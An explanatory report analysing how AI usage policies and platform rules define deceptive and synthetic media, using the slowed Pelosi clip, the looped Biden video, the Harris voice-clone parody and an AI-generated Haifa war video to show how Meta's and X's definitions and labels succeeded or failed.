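# How AI usage policies define deceptive and synthetic content, and how those definitions are exploited and revised

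## What is a usage policy, and what does a definition do in it?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video on request, and social media platforms distribute the results to very large audiences. AI developers and platform companies both publish rules on deceptive material and on AI-generated material. Each rule depends on a definition, and disputes about the rules are often about a few words in that definition.

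Three terms recur. Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered. A deepfake is realistic synthetic media showing a person or event in a way that did not happen. A cheapfake misleads with ordinary editing, such as slowing, looping or cutting a recording, and involves no AI. Researchers use these words less strictly. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) collects definitions from the academic literature. Only some of them make deception part of the meaning, and one applies the word to synthetic tissue images for training diagnostic tools. A company that removes posts or closes accounts needs a stricter definition, so it writes its own.

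### Three kinds of rule

A usage policy, or acceptable use policy, is an AI developer's set of rules for what people may do or produce with its models. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, explains that developers make these rules legally binding by writing them into terms of service or licences. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), for example, forbid "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", while Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has separate sections on disinformation, deceptive campaigns and elections.

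Developers enforce these rules partly through the model. They filter some material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, and run filters over prompts and outputs. They also act against users. Anthropic monitors use of its products and may warn users, throttle their access, or suspend or close their accounts. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and it lets users appeal. A model's refusals do not exactly match what the policy forbids, and Anthropic notes that a blocked output does not by itself indicate a violation.

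Community standards are the rules a social media platform sets for what users may post and share. TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with California's attorney general, describes how a large platform applies them. Automated systems check each item before it appears, remove clear violations and pass doubtful cases to human moderators. TikTok can delete the item, suspend some of the account's features, issue a warning or ban the account. It can also leave a video up but keep it out of the main recommendation feed. TikTok can label AI content too, and can do so automatically when a file carries provenance metadata, which is embedded information about how the file was made.

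The third kind of rule is in the licence of a model that anyone can download. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. Of the nearly 650,000 that had a licence, 12.1% had one that restricts how people may use the model, while 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence, which does not. Well-known models with restrictions include Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

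Licence restrictions are the hardest to enforce because users run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot observe prompts, filter outputs or close accounts. Their legal footing is also uncertain, because they are copyright licences and, as Klyman points out, it is unclear whether copyright protects a trained model at all. Companies will probably comply anyway to avoid legal risk, but someone making fakes at home has much less reason to.

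A single fake clip can fall under all of these sets of rules, and each rule-maker knows something different about it. A developer that hosts its own model can see the request, which may reveal what the user wanted, but it seldom learns where the clip ended up. A platform can see the clip, its caption and its audience, but often has to guess which tool made it. A developer that released its model for download usually has none of this information. A definition that depends on the maker's purpose is therefore easier for some firms to apply than for others.

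### How a definition is built

A definition in a policy is a list of elements, and a post or request falls under the rule only if it meets every one. OpenAI's clause on likeness, for example, forbids using someone's likeness without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". It has three elements: the likeness belongs to a real person, that person has not consented, and the result could pass for genuine. The clause mentions a photorealistic image or voice only as an example of a likeness. A video of a consenting actor does not meet the second element and an obvious cartoon does not meet the third, so neither breaks this clause, though either may break other rules.

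Six elements recur in rules on deceptive and synthetic content: technique, medium, the act shown, the subject, the effect or intent, and the exceptions.

The technique specified in a definition determines whether a rule covers only AI or any form of editing. European Union law has both kinds of definition. The AI Act defines a deep fake as image, audio or video content that AI has generated or manipulated. The Digital Services Act, which governs platforms, uses nearly the same wording but doesn't mention AI. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) follow European Commission guidelines in interpreting the Digital Services Act's wording as technology-neutral, so it could cover Photoshop work and even video game footage.

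The medium, act and subject in a definition specify what an item must look like. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) collected the wording of rules on many platforms, including Pornhub and Patreon. Pornhub's ban on deepfakes concerns a person's image "in picture or video" and covers both acting and speaking, so it does not cover a cloned voice with no picture. Patreon, a site where fans pay creators, includes audio and covers events and scenes as well as people. A fabricated photograph of a collapsed bridge with nobody on it therefore meets Patreon's definition but not Pornhub's.

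The EU definitions cover only content that resembles "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events. Read strictly, they exclude a realistic video of an invented person at an invented protest, though some legal scholars argue for a wider reading based on the law's purpose.

A definition can depend on the content's effect or on its maker's intent. The AI Act's test is whether content would falsely appear authentic to a viewer, which is an effect. Pornhub's wording concerns manipulation "to deceive or mislead", which points to intent. Patreon requires neither, only that the scene is not real. Intent is harder for moderators to judge, because the file itself rarely shows why someone made it.

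Exceptions, or carve-outs, exclude content that the other elements would cover. Anthropic's rule against impersonation, for example, does not prohibit "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". The rule still covers satire that is not clearly disclosed.

Meta's *Misinformation*, the community standard for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, shows how the parts of a definition work together. Its passage on manipulated media covers photorealistic images or video, and realistic-sounding audio, that someone has digitally created or altered, if the content concerns an important public issue and poses "a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public". It applies only to content that breaks no other standard, and the usual remedy is a label, which Meta "may" add. The technique element is broad, since any digital alteration counts, and the definition doesn't limit the act shown. The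 effect element narrows it. A flawless fake of two private citizens quarrelling would probably fail the public importance requirement, and the words "particularly" and "materially" leave much to the moderator's judgment.

Suppose someone uses ordinary editing software to cut footage of a mayor laughing at a dinner into footage of a memorial service, so that the mayor seems to laugh at grieving families. Nobody in the clip speaks. The clip breaks a platform's rule against video that someone has altered in a way likely to mislead viewers about a real person's conduct. The table adds conditions to this rule one at a time.

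| Condition added to the rule | Does the clip still break it? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| The alteration used AI | No: the editor used ordinary software |
| The person appears to speak words they never spoke | No: the mayor says nothing |
| The poster meant to cause harm | Only if a moderator can establish the motive |
| Satire is exempt | Perhaps not, if the caption calls it satire |

The deception is the same in every row. Facebook's 2020 rule on manipulated media contained both the AI condition and the speech condition. The two EU laws also differ on this clip, which meets the wording of the Digital Services Act but falls outside the AI Act's definition of a deep fake.

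In set notation, a rule with elements E₁ to Eₙ and carve-outs X₁ to Xₘ covers (E₁ ∩ … ∩ Eₙ) \ (X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₘ). Adding an element or carve-out never enlarges the covered set and may shrink it, so a long, detailed definition can be very narrow. Adding alternatives within an element, as in "image, audio or video", can enlarge the set.

### Rules that miss and rules that overreach

A rule is under-inclusive when it misses harms it was meant to stop, and over-inclusive when it covers harmless content. Both terms depend on the rule's aim. An AI-only rule is under-inclusive if the aim is to keep voters from being deceived, because it doesn't cover the mayor's clip, but omitting that clip is not a failure if the aim is to tell viewers when AI made something. A rule can also be under-inclusive and over-inclusive at once. For example, a ban on all AI-altered video would allow the mayor's clip and forbid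 a holiday film whose owner had used AI to clean up the sound.

Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, locates the difficulty in deciding how much AI involvement should count. Beauty filters, AI-generated captions, extended backgrounds and swapped faces all involve AI, but they affect what viewers believe in very different ways. Sekwenz argues that the useful test is whether AI has materially changed what the content communicates. The Commission's guidelines take a similar approach, excluding cropping, colour adjustment and compression but including face modifications and the removal or insertion of objects.

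Firms draw this line in different places. TikTok's *Misleading and false content*, part of its advertising rules, exempts "insignificant AI edits" from disclosure and includes removing or modifying backgrounds among them. That seems harmless for a portrait, but in an ad for a holiday rental the background may be what the customer is paying for, and the advertiser would have to check TikTok's other rules on misleading claims to know whether adding a sea view is acceptable.

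### What two surveys counted

How common are careful definitions? Two surveys, one of developers and one of platforms, give the best available picture, though both have aged.

Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. For each developer, Klyman looked first at the terms of service, then at the licence of the firm's main model if the terms contained no suitable restrictions, and then at any separate document that either of them made binding. Klyman listed every prohibited use in each policy, line by line, and then checked all 30 policies against the combined list of 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute, a laboratory in the United Arab Emirates, contained six.

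Misinformation and disinformation tied with harassment as the most common specific prohibition. Each appeared in 26 of the 30 policies, while 21 explicitly named child sexual abuse material. Klyman takes this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm. That may be right, but all 30 policies also prohibited illegal content, which includes child sexual abuse material.

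Klyman's figure of 127 reflects variety of wording as well as variety of harm, because it counts overlapping prohibitions separately when their phrasing differs. It also gives little indication of how broad each ban is. AI21 Labs and Inflection banned misinformation outright, whereas the Technology Innovation Institute banned only verifiable disinformation with intent to cause harm. A longer list of bans doesn't necessarily make a policy stricter. Developers of downloadable models averaged more restrictions than developers of closed ones (24.5 against 20), and one explanation Klyman offers is that a ban puts little burden on a developer that cannot enforce it.

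The count reflects the policies as they stood at the time, and OpenAI alone has logged three updates to its policy since then. The policies are still uneven, however. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), a later comparison of five developers, describes the use policies of xAI, DeepSeek and Google as much more minimal and broad than the others.

Gao and colleagues did the equivalent work for 40 popular social media platforms. Between April and June 2025, they scraped the platforms' policy pages, help centres and official blogs, and kept 431 passages on AI-generated content. Twenty-seven platforms stated rules for such content. Of these, 25 applied existing rules on matters such as impersonation or abuse to AI content, and 18 had provisions on disclosure or labelling. Only nine platforms defined AI-generated content or a related term: DeviantArt, Medium, Patreon, Pixiv, Pornhub, Stack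 Overflow, TikTok, X and YouTube.

The study records what platforms published at one point in time, which may differ from what they do. The scraper could miss PDF files and pages that blocked it. Facebook, Instagram and Threads count as three platforms although they share Meta's standards, so the 27 are not 27 independent choices. The 13 silent platforms still had general rules that applied to AI content. The figure of nine understates how common definitions are, since it excludes Meta, whose passage on manipulated media is effectively a definition. Even so, a user of most of these sites in mid-2025 could find rules about AI content but not what counted as AI content.

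Where definitions did exist, they differed. TikTok's definition covered images, video or audio "generated or modified by deep- or machine-learning processes", with no minimum amount of AI. Pixiv, a Japanese site for illustration and fiction, covered only work in which AI carries out "all or most of the production process". An illustrator who draws a figure by hand and lets AI fill in the sky has made AI-generated content by TikTok's definition but not by Pixiv's. A short story written by a chatbot counts only under Pixiv's definition, which applies to text, because TikTok's does not mention text.

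Pixiv and TikTok were solving different problems. When pixiv (2022) announced its policy, it wanted to help users tell AI-generated work from other posts, with a search filter and separate rankings. For that purpose, the main question is whether a person or AI did most of the work. TikTok is mainly concerned that viewers might mistake a fake for the real thing, and a small alteration can be enough to fool them.

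TikTok's definition is broad, but its labeling duty is narrower. TikTok (2025) requires people to label realistic AI-generated content, so a cartoon drawn entirely by AI meets the definition but needs no label. The word "realistic" appears in the labeling rule, not the definition, but it narrows the duty as much as adding another element to the definition would.

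## Why did the first deepfake rules miss the best-known fake videos?

On 22 May 2019 a Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted a video in which US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi seemed to slur her words at a public event. Some viewers wondered whether she was drunk or ill. Valverde (2019) checked the video for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Viral video of Nancy Pelosi slowed down her speech* and rated it "Pants on Fire".

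Journalists at the news agency AFP found that the Pelosi footage had been slowed to around 75% of normal speed, TheJournal.ie reported. Slowing a recording deepens the voice, and the editor appears to have adjusted the pitch to hide this. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told PolitiFact that it was "a pretty low-tech manipulation". A second clip of Pelosi circulated at about the same time, in which Fox Business had strung together moments where she stumbled or repeated herself, all played at normal speed.

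The slowed clip drew millions of views within 48 hours, according to testimony at a U.S. House of Representatives (2019) hearing the next month. The hearing's opening remarks called the clip a cheapfake.

YouTube deleted copies of the video as people reposted them, and a spokesperson told Mother Jones (2019) that the videos violated its policies. Facebook left the video up even after two of its fact-checking partners had rated it false. Facebook said it had no policy requiring posts to be true, according to a Washington Post report that NDTV carried. It reduced the clip's distribution and warned people who viewed or shared it. Twitter declined to comment, and copies stayed online there too.

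Pelosi said she no longer believed that Facebook was spreading false information "unwittingly", according to Courthouse News. But the clip was unusual only in its reach, according to an article from Poynter (2019), a journalism institute, which noted that fact-checkers around the world regularly debunk lightly edited videos. That is a fair description, and it makes the clip a useful test, because a rule that misses it will also miss a great deal of ordinary misinformation.

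### Facebook's rule, element by element

Facebook announced a ban on some deepfakes on 6 January 2020, ahead of that year's presidential election. Monika Bickert, its vice president for global policy management, wrote the announcement, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020) reproduces the wording. Facebook would remove a post that met all of these conditions:

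1. It was a video.
2. AI or machine learning had produced it, by merging, replacing or superimposing content so that the result looked authentic.
3. It would probably mislead someone into thinking that its subject had said words they never said.
4. The editing went beyond adjustments for clarity or quality, and an average person would not notice it.

The rules exempted parody and satire, as well as video edited solely to omit words or change their order.

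The slowed Pelosi clip meets the first condition and probably the fourth, since the corrected pitch helped to hide the edit. It fails the second because the editor used no AI, and the third because Pelosi did say every word and the edit changed only how she sounded. Even without the AI condition, Facebook's rule would not have covered the clip. The Fox Business compilation fails the same two conditions, and the exception for omitted words would probably have protected it anyway.

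That carve-out made no distinction between routine trimming and cuts that change what a speaker meant. News programmes trim speeches every day, and a rule against all omissions would catch them, but removing the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The week Facebook announced the rule, Joan Donovan, who led research on online manipulation at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, told Congress about a clip of Joe Biden, taken from unaltered footage, in which he seemed to endorse a white supremacist talking point. Platforms had refused to take it down, and millions of people had seen it.

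*Facebook Deepfake Video Ban May Set Off 'Cat and Mouse' Game* (Newcomb, 2020) reported that Bickert described the videos the rule covered as "still rare on the internet" but expected them to become a bigger problem. The rule therefore addressed a threat that Facebook anticipated, while the kind of video that had embarrassed the company the year before remained on the platform.

### Bickert before Congress

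On 8 January Bickert testified to a House subcommittee on consumer protection (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Americans at Risk*, 2021). Jan Schakowsky, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the hearing, called the new rule "wholly inadequate" because it would have done nothing about the Pelosi video. Bickert agreed that the video "would not fall under that policy", though Facebook's other rules on misinformation would still apply. Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, asked why Facebook didn't simply take it down. Bickert replied that the company preferred to give people more information about material in public debate. Bickert said Facebook had labelled the clip false in 2019 but could have sent it to fact-checkers faster and made the label clearer. By the time of the hearing, Facebook was covering such posts with a "false information" screen that users had to click through.

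Facebook answered the charge that its rule was too narrow by pointing to its fact-checkers. More than 50 organisations worked with the company and could rate a photo or video as false regardless of how it was made. Bickert argued in the announcement, quoted in Hyperallergic's *Critics Say Facebook's Measures to Limit Manipulated Videos Are Insufficient* (2020), that removing every such video would only leave copies elsewhere online, without Facebook's warning.

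Critics doubted that this second route, fact-checking, would be enough. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces new policy on deepfakes & other manipulated media* (2020) summarises their argument that simple editing tools accounted for most of the manipulated media on the platform and that fact-checking was too slow to stop it spreading. At the hearing, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology said the fact-checking services were "massively understaffed". Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked how long it took on average for a suspicious post to reach fact-checkers and for Facebook to act on their verdict. Bickert said it depended and gave no average.

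The questions also exposed some vagueness in the rule. Larry Bucshon, an Indiana Republican, asked who "the average person" was. Bickert said Facebook had been discussing such questions with more than 50 experts, but she offered no definition. Frank Pallone, who chaired the full committee, paraphrased the rule as covering videos "intended to mislead", and Bickert agreed. Bickert later told Yvette Clarke of New York that the definition concerned the effect on viewers more than intent, which the published wording supports.

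Donovan considered cheapfakes the wider threat but said she understood why Facebook wanted a separate, narrow policy for deepfakes. She had doubts about detection, because nobody yet had a consistent way to find deepfakes. That weakens the case for a rule that covers only AI-made videos, since moderators who cannot tell AI from ordinary editing cannot apply it reliably even to deepfakes.

### Twitter asked about context and harm

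Twitter announced its own rule a month after Facebook and began to apply it on 5 March 2020. Roth and Achuthan, the managers who wrote the announcement, set out three questions:

- Had someone significantly altered or fabricated the media? Relevant factors included changes to "composition, sequence, timing, or framing", added or deleted sound, and simulated footage of a real person.
- Had the user shared it deceptively? Moderators would look at the text of the tweet, the user's profile and any linked websites.
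- Was it likely to cause serious harm, such as a threat to someone's physical safety, widespread unrest or voter suppression?

Under its rule, Twitter could label altered media, warn users before they retweeted it, or reduce its visibility. If the media was also deceptive and likely to cause harm, Twitter would probably remove it. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that the rule applied to photos as well as videos, whether or not AI was used to alter them.

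For the Pelosi clip, the answer to the first question is clearly yes, because slowing a video changes its timing. The answer to the second would also be yes if a tweet presented the clip as proof that she was drunk. The third is less clear, since ridicule of a politician is not among the listed harms. Under Twitter's rule, the clip would therefore probably have received a label, as it did on Facebook. The main difference was that Facebook relied on an outside fact-checker to rate the clip, while Twitter's own staff could label it because it had been altered. Twitter's rule also covered changes of sequence, which Facebook exempted.

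Public consultation pushed Twitter towards labels. More than 6,500 people responded to the draft, and nearly nine in ten thought warning labels on significantly altered content acceptable. In the United States, 55% thought it acceptable to remove all misleading altered media. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures are weak evidence about users in general. The broader rule also left more room for judgement, a drawback The Next Web criticised in its headline, *Twitter's new manipulated media rules leave a lot of gray area* (2020).

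### The Harris video and the parody question

Twitter, later renamed X, had changed the wording by April 2023. X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) joined the three tests with "and", so X would label or remove a post only if the media was significantly and deceptively altered, the user shared it deceptively or with false context, and it was likely to cause serious harm, affect public safety or create widespread confusion on public issues. In 2020 a label had required only the first test. The new text also allowed memes and satire, provided they caused no "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media".

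In July 2024 Elon Musk, the owner of X, reposted a video that tested this wording. Christopher Kohls, who posts as Mr Reagan, had made it from a real Kamala Harris campaign advertisement by cutting pictures of Donald Trump and J.D. Vance, adding pictures of Biden, and replacing Harris's voice with an AI clone that calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls described the video as a parody when he posted it. Eight hours later Musk reposted it with only "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Elon Musk shares manipulated Harris video, in seeming violation of X's policies* (2024). By the time of that report, Musk's post had drawn 98 million views. Musk did not clarify what the video was until late on Sunday, two days after the repost, according to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*.

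Much of the coverage treated the repost as a breach of X's rules. The Council on Foreign Relations (2024) said that Musk had "ostensibly violated" his own platform's policy. Leiden University's *Does Elon Musk have to abide by his own code of conduct* (2024) treated the missing disclaimer as decisive, on the understanding that X allowed such content if it carried a clear disclaimer. But X's policy on manipulated media did not require a disclaimer on single posts. Whether Musk broke the rule depends on the three tests.

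The video clearly met the first condition. Kohls had fabricated a real person's voice, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk shares AI-faked video of Kamala Harris on X without disclaimer* notes that he confirmed using AI to do it. On the second, Musk made no false statement about the video, but he dropped the word that told viewers what it was, and X's test included context that "could result in confusion". The case is weaker on the third. Platformer's *Welcome to the shitpost election* considered it "fairly self-evident" that the clip was a parody. Indicator's *Faked Up 11* called it "more meme than misinformation" and doubted that a warning label could help anyone who had believed it. Neither outlet measured what viewers thought, but if they were right, the video caused no widespread confusion and the satire exception covered it.

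The Harris video shows why a parody exception is hard to write. The same file can be clear satire on one account and ambiguous on another, because the caption doesn't stay with it when it is shared. Facebook's 2020 exception applied to "content that is parody or satire", so a moderator would judge the video itself. X's exception depended on whether people were confused, which can change with every repost.

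X has since rewritten the policy. Its *Authenticity* (2025) covers manipulated media "shared as authentic" and replaces the exception for memes and satire with a general permission to share such media in "non-deceptive ways". Under that wording, the argument about Musk would depend on whether "This is amazing" presents a video as genuine, and it is hard to say that it does. The 2025 text also makes genuine footage with false context a separate category. The 2023 text, read literally, covered such footage only if it had also been altered, although its opening sentence mentioned out-of-context media. X nonetheless told California's attorney general, in its *California Terms of Service Report* (2025), that it had merged its policies "without removing or changing any current policy language". The report includes a marked-up comparison of the old and new versions.

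A newer X rule again covers only AI-generated media. Since March 2026, creators in X's revenue-sharing programme lose their payments for 90 days if they post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing the AI, and permanently if they do it again. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) called the rule "notably narrow". 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) points out that people have long passed off old war footage as new. The payment rule doesn't cover that footage, which falls only under X's general policy on out-of-context media.

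### The looped Biden video

The best-documented test of Facebook's January 2020 rule was an edited video of President Biden, copies of which went viral in January 2023 while the rule was still in force. In October 2022, Biden had voted in the US midterm elections with an adult granddaughter who was voting for the first time. They exchanged "I Voted" stickers, and he placed one above her chest, where she had indicated, and kissed her on the cheek. Someone later looped the moment of contact so that he appeared to touch her breast repeatedly.

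In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second version set to a sexual song lyric, with a caption calling Biden "a sick pedophile". Another user reported it as hate speech, and Facebook's system closed the report without review. The person who reported it appealed, and when a human reviewer left the post up, took the case to the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to rule on such disputes. The post had about 30 views and no shares.

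Meta's *Altered Video of President Biden* explains why the company left the video up. The manipulated media rule did not apply because the clip was not made with AI and did not show Biden saying something he hadn't said. The caption broke no rule either. Meta's hate speech policy prohibits attacks on people based on characteristics such as race or religion, which the caption did not make, and its bullying policy allows criminal allegations against adults, even contemptuous ones.

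Fact-checkers, whom Bickert had presented in 2020 as the remedy for everything else, did not catch the post. Meta's system prioritized widely seen posts, and hardly anyone had seen this one. The Board thought it reasonable to give such a post low priority. Fact-checkers had already rated other copies of the loop, but they had rated the video and caption together. Meta therefore applied those ratings only to posts with the same video and a matching caption, and this post's caption was different. A fact-checked video could thus escape its label if someone wrote a new caption.

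In *Altered Video of President Biden* (5 February 2024), the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision. It agreed that the clip met neither the AI condition nor the speech condition. The majority added that the looping was obvious and viewers could easily spot the edit. A minority thought the clip could still mislead an average user. Some members wanted Meta to remove it even under the existing standards, as false evidence of a serious crime.

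The table applies the 2020 rule to four kinds of fake. The last two are hypothetical: an audio-only AI clone of a politician's voice and a realistic AI-generated photograph of a politician.

| Element of Facebook's 2020 rule | Slowed Pelosi clip | Looped Biden clip | Cloned voice recording | Fake photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a video | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AI produced it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
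| The subject seems to say words they never said | No: the words are hers | No: it shows an act | Yes | No |
| An average person would miss the editing | Probably | No, according to the Board's majority | Yes, if the clone is good | Yes, if the image is good |
| A carve-out applies | No | None clearly | Only if it is parody or satire | Only if it is parody or satire |
| Facebook removes it under this rule | No | No | No | No |

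The cloned voice fails only one condition, that the content be video. If its maker had laid the same audio over real footage of the politician speaking and adjusted the lips to match, the result would meet every condition. Yet the audio alone may well be more deceptive. The Oversight Board noted that audio can offer fewer clues that it is fake, and its co-chair Michael McConnell, in a statement from the Board, called the lack of any coverage of audio fakes perhaps the most worrying gap.

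More broadly, the Board called the rule "incoherent" and said it focused on how people make content instead of the harm it does. Meta had explained that in 2020 it considered videos of speech the most misleading and the easiest to detect reliably. The Board doubted that this still held in 2024. It also saw no good reason to single out AI, because the experts it consulted broadly agreed that other kinds of editing were more common and not necessarily less misleading. It added that nobody could reliably tell AI-made content from other content at scale.

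Meta had also published the rule in two places with different wording. One version, read literally, applied only if viewers wrongly believed that AI had made the video, which is presumably the reverse of what Meta meant. The more basic problem was that neither version identified a harm beyond people being misled, which alone does not justify restricting speech under the human rights standards that the Board applies.

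The Board made three recommendations:

1. Meta should extend the rule to audio, to content showing people doing things they did not do, and to content made or altered by any method.
2. It should define, in one unified policy, the harms it wants to prevent, such as interference with the right to vote.
3. It should stop removing manipulated media that breaks no other rule and label it instead. The label should attach to the media itself and appear on every identical copy.

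The third would have closed the gap that the new caption opened. The first does not cover photographs. The Board left them out for the time being because it feared that if Meta labelled only a small share of fake pictures, people would trust the unlabelled ones more.

The first recommendation alone would not have brought the Biden post within the old rule either, because the rule covered only edits that an average person would miss, and the majority thought the looping was obvious. The Board still said that Meta should label such content in future. In effect, it proposed a lower threshold for a label than for removal. To be labeled, media had to be significantly altered and potentially misleading, but the alteration did not have to be hidden.

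Meta accepted all three recommendations and agreed that its approach had been "too narrow". It said that when it wrote the rule, realistic AI-generated content was rare and the main concern was video. It replaced removal with labels during 2024.

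## Did labels close the gap that the removal rule had left?

On 5 April 2024 Meta announced that it would stop removing manipulated media that broke none of its other rules and would label it instead. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, Meta would label video, audio and images whenever it detected signs of AI or the uploader disclosed its use.

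The new policy covered much more than the 2020 rule, which applied only to AI-made video of people seeming to say words they never said. The slowed Pelosi clip, the looped Biden clip, a cloned voice and a fake photograph could now all qualify for some kind of label. But the remedy was weaker, because Meta leaves labelled posts up and doesn't demote them or drop them from recommendations. People who try to share one may see a pop-up first, which may slow its spread a little.

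The Board had recommended labels partly for reasons of scale, pointing out that the reach of fact-checking varied by language and market, whereas Meta could label a post as soon as it had identified the manipulation. But a fact-checker's "false" rating can reduce how widely a post spreads, which a label does not do. Facebook had used fact-checking against the Pelosi clip in 2019, but in January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and move to Community Notes, in which users write the corrections.

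### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Meta's "Made with AI" labels began to appear in May 2024, and photographers soon found them on real pictures. Pete Souza, Barack Obama's former White House photographer, found one on a photograph of a basketball game. Editing programs were adding an AI marker to a file's metadata even after light retouching, and Meta's system applied the label based on that marker, regardless of how much of the picture had changed.

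On 1 July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info", which people could tap for an explanation. In September it moved the label into the post's menu for images that AI had only edited, but kept it visible on images that AI had generated outright.

The new wording was more accurate, because metadata can show that someone used an AI tool but not that the tool made the picture. The move into the menu is harder to defend, because it makes a label's visibility depend on how much of the picture AI made. If someone uses AI to put a weapon in a real protester's hand, the picture gets the less visible label even though the edit changes its whole meaning, while a generated sunset gets the prominent one. Under Sekwenz's test of whether AI has materially changed what the content communicates, the protester picture would get the prominent label and the sunset the less visible one.

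### What puts a label on a post

Meta has never fully explained its labels to its users. The only detailed public description is in the Board's own decisions, as the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) points out. Meta has three labels for manipulated media:

| Label | What qualifies | How the label reaches the post |
|---|---|---|
| AI info | Content that carries an AI marker or that the uploader says is AI-made | Automatically for still images with the right metadata; for video and audio, only if the uploader discloses |
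| High Risk | Digitally created or altered content that is especially likely to mislead people seriously about something of public importance | Meta's in-house policy staff add it after reviewing the post |
| High Risk AI | The same, with reliable signs that AI made or altered the content | Meta's in-house policy staff add it after reviewing the post |

Each route has a weakness. Some image generators don't write the metadata that Meta looks for, and anyone can strip it out before posting. Disclosure depends on the uploader's honesty. Meta requires it for photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but told the Board that it penalises people only after repeated failures to disclose, and only when a case reaches its policy staff. The penalty may be reduced distribution or the temporary loss of some account features. Meta warns of penalties in its published policy but does not describe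 them there.

Ordinary moderators cannot apply the stronger labels, which depend on someone or something escalating the post to Meta's policy team.

All four fakes from the 2020 table fall within the policy, but only the AI-generated photograph can get a label without help from its maker or Meta's staff. The photograph gets a label automatically if its metadata survives, but a screenshot of it probably does not. A cloned voice gets one if the person who made it discloses that it is AI-generated. The slowed Pelosi clip involves no AI, so it can get only the High Risk label, and only if it reaches the policy team.

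A case from the Philippines had already shown this problem with an older kind of fake. After former president Rodrigo Duterte was extradited to the International Criminal Court in March 2025, a Facebook user shared protest footage paired with pro-Duterte chants. In *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label*, the Oversight Board agreed that the video could stay up, but found that Meta should have labelled it because it had significant potential to deceive people on a matter of public importance. The Board also asked Meta to explain its labels publicly.

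### The Haifa video

On 15 June 2025, two days into a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that presented itself as a news source posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings, smoke and rubble. Text over the video described it as live from Haifa, in northern Israel. The person who posted it was in the Philippines. The page had 161,000 followers, and the post drew more than 700,000 views.

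Six people reported the video a total of nine times, but Meta's systems did not send it to a human reviewer. An automated classifier did send it to outside fact-checkers on the day it appeared, but they never reviewed it. This was not unusual, because Meta flags more posts than they can review. The news agency AFP had already debunked a video, first seen on TikTok, whose frames matched this one. Several commenters also wrote that AI had made this video.

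Someone who had reported the video appealed to the Oversight Board, which took the case in November 2025. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) defended leaving the post up, saying that Meta removes misinformation only when it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. The statement did not discuss a label. Meta later told the Board that its policy staff had not examined the video until the Board selected the case, and that by then too much time had passed for a label to be relevant.

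That argument is circular. Only Meta's policy staff can apply the stronger labels, and nobody sent them the post until the Board did, at which point Meta answered that it was too late. If delay cancels the need for a label, no appeal to the Board could ever produce one in time. The Board's researchers also found several versions of the video, and screenshots of it, on Meta's platforms weeks after the first post, none of them labeled.

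On 10 March 2026, the Board agreed with Meta that the video did not meet the threshold for removal, because an exaggerated picture of damage in Haifa was unlikely to lead Israeli civilians to attack anyone or to change what their government did. But it found that the post needed a High Risk AI label, because the page was posing as a news outlet, the text claimed the footage was live, and people under missile fire were looking for reliable information. The video also had visible signs of AI generation, such as unrealistic white birds. Some members thought a label was not enough and wanted Meta to demote such posts or stop recommending them during wars.

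The Board also identified a technical weakness that the Biden case had already exposed. When fact-checkers rate a video, Meta extends the rating only to identical and near-identical copies. A new caption had been enough to prevent this in the Biden case, and the Board suspected that text added to this video had kept AFP's rating from reaching it.

The video eventually came down because of the administrators' conduct, not its content. After the Board asked who was behind the page, Meta investigated, found that the administrators had broken its rules on fake identities, spam and account integrity, and disabled three accounts, which removed the page and everything on it. Until then the page had been eligible to earn money through Stars, a scheme in which viewers pay creators. The Board concluded that enforcing the rules on account behaviour earlier could have prevented the harm. That may be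 the most practical lesson of the case, since a page of this kind will never disclose its use of AI but can still be identified by its conduct.

### Meta's reply, recommendation by recommendation

The Board attached seven recommendations to the ruling. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, a human rights organisation, said Meta's answer would determine whether the decision had "any real impact". Meta replied on 8 May 2026, and Khaled Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, reviewed the reply in a blog post, *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*.

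| The Board asked Meta to | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Write a separate community standard for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Stop relying only on outside partners to spot dangerous misinformation in a crisis | Says its existing processes already do this |
| Show users the provenance information in a file whenever it exists | Partly implemented |
| Invest in better detection of AI audio, video and images | Partly implemented |
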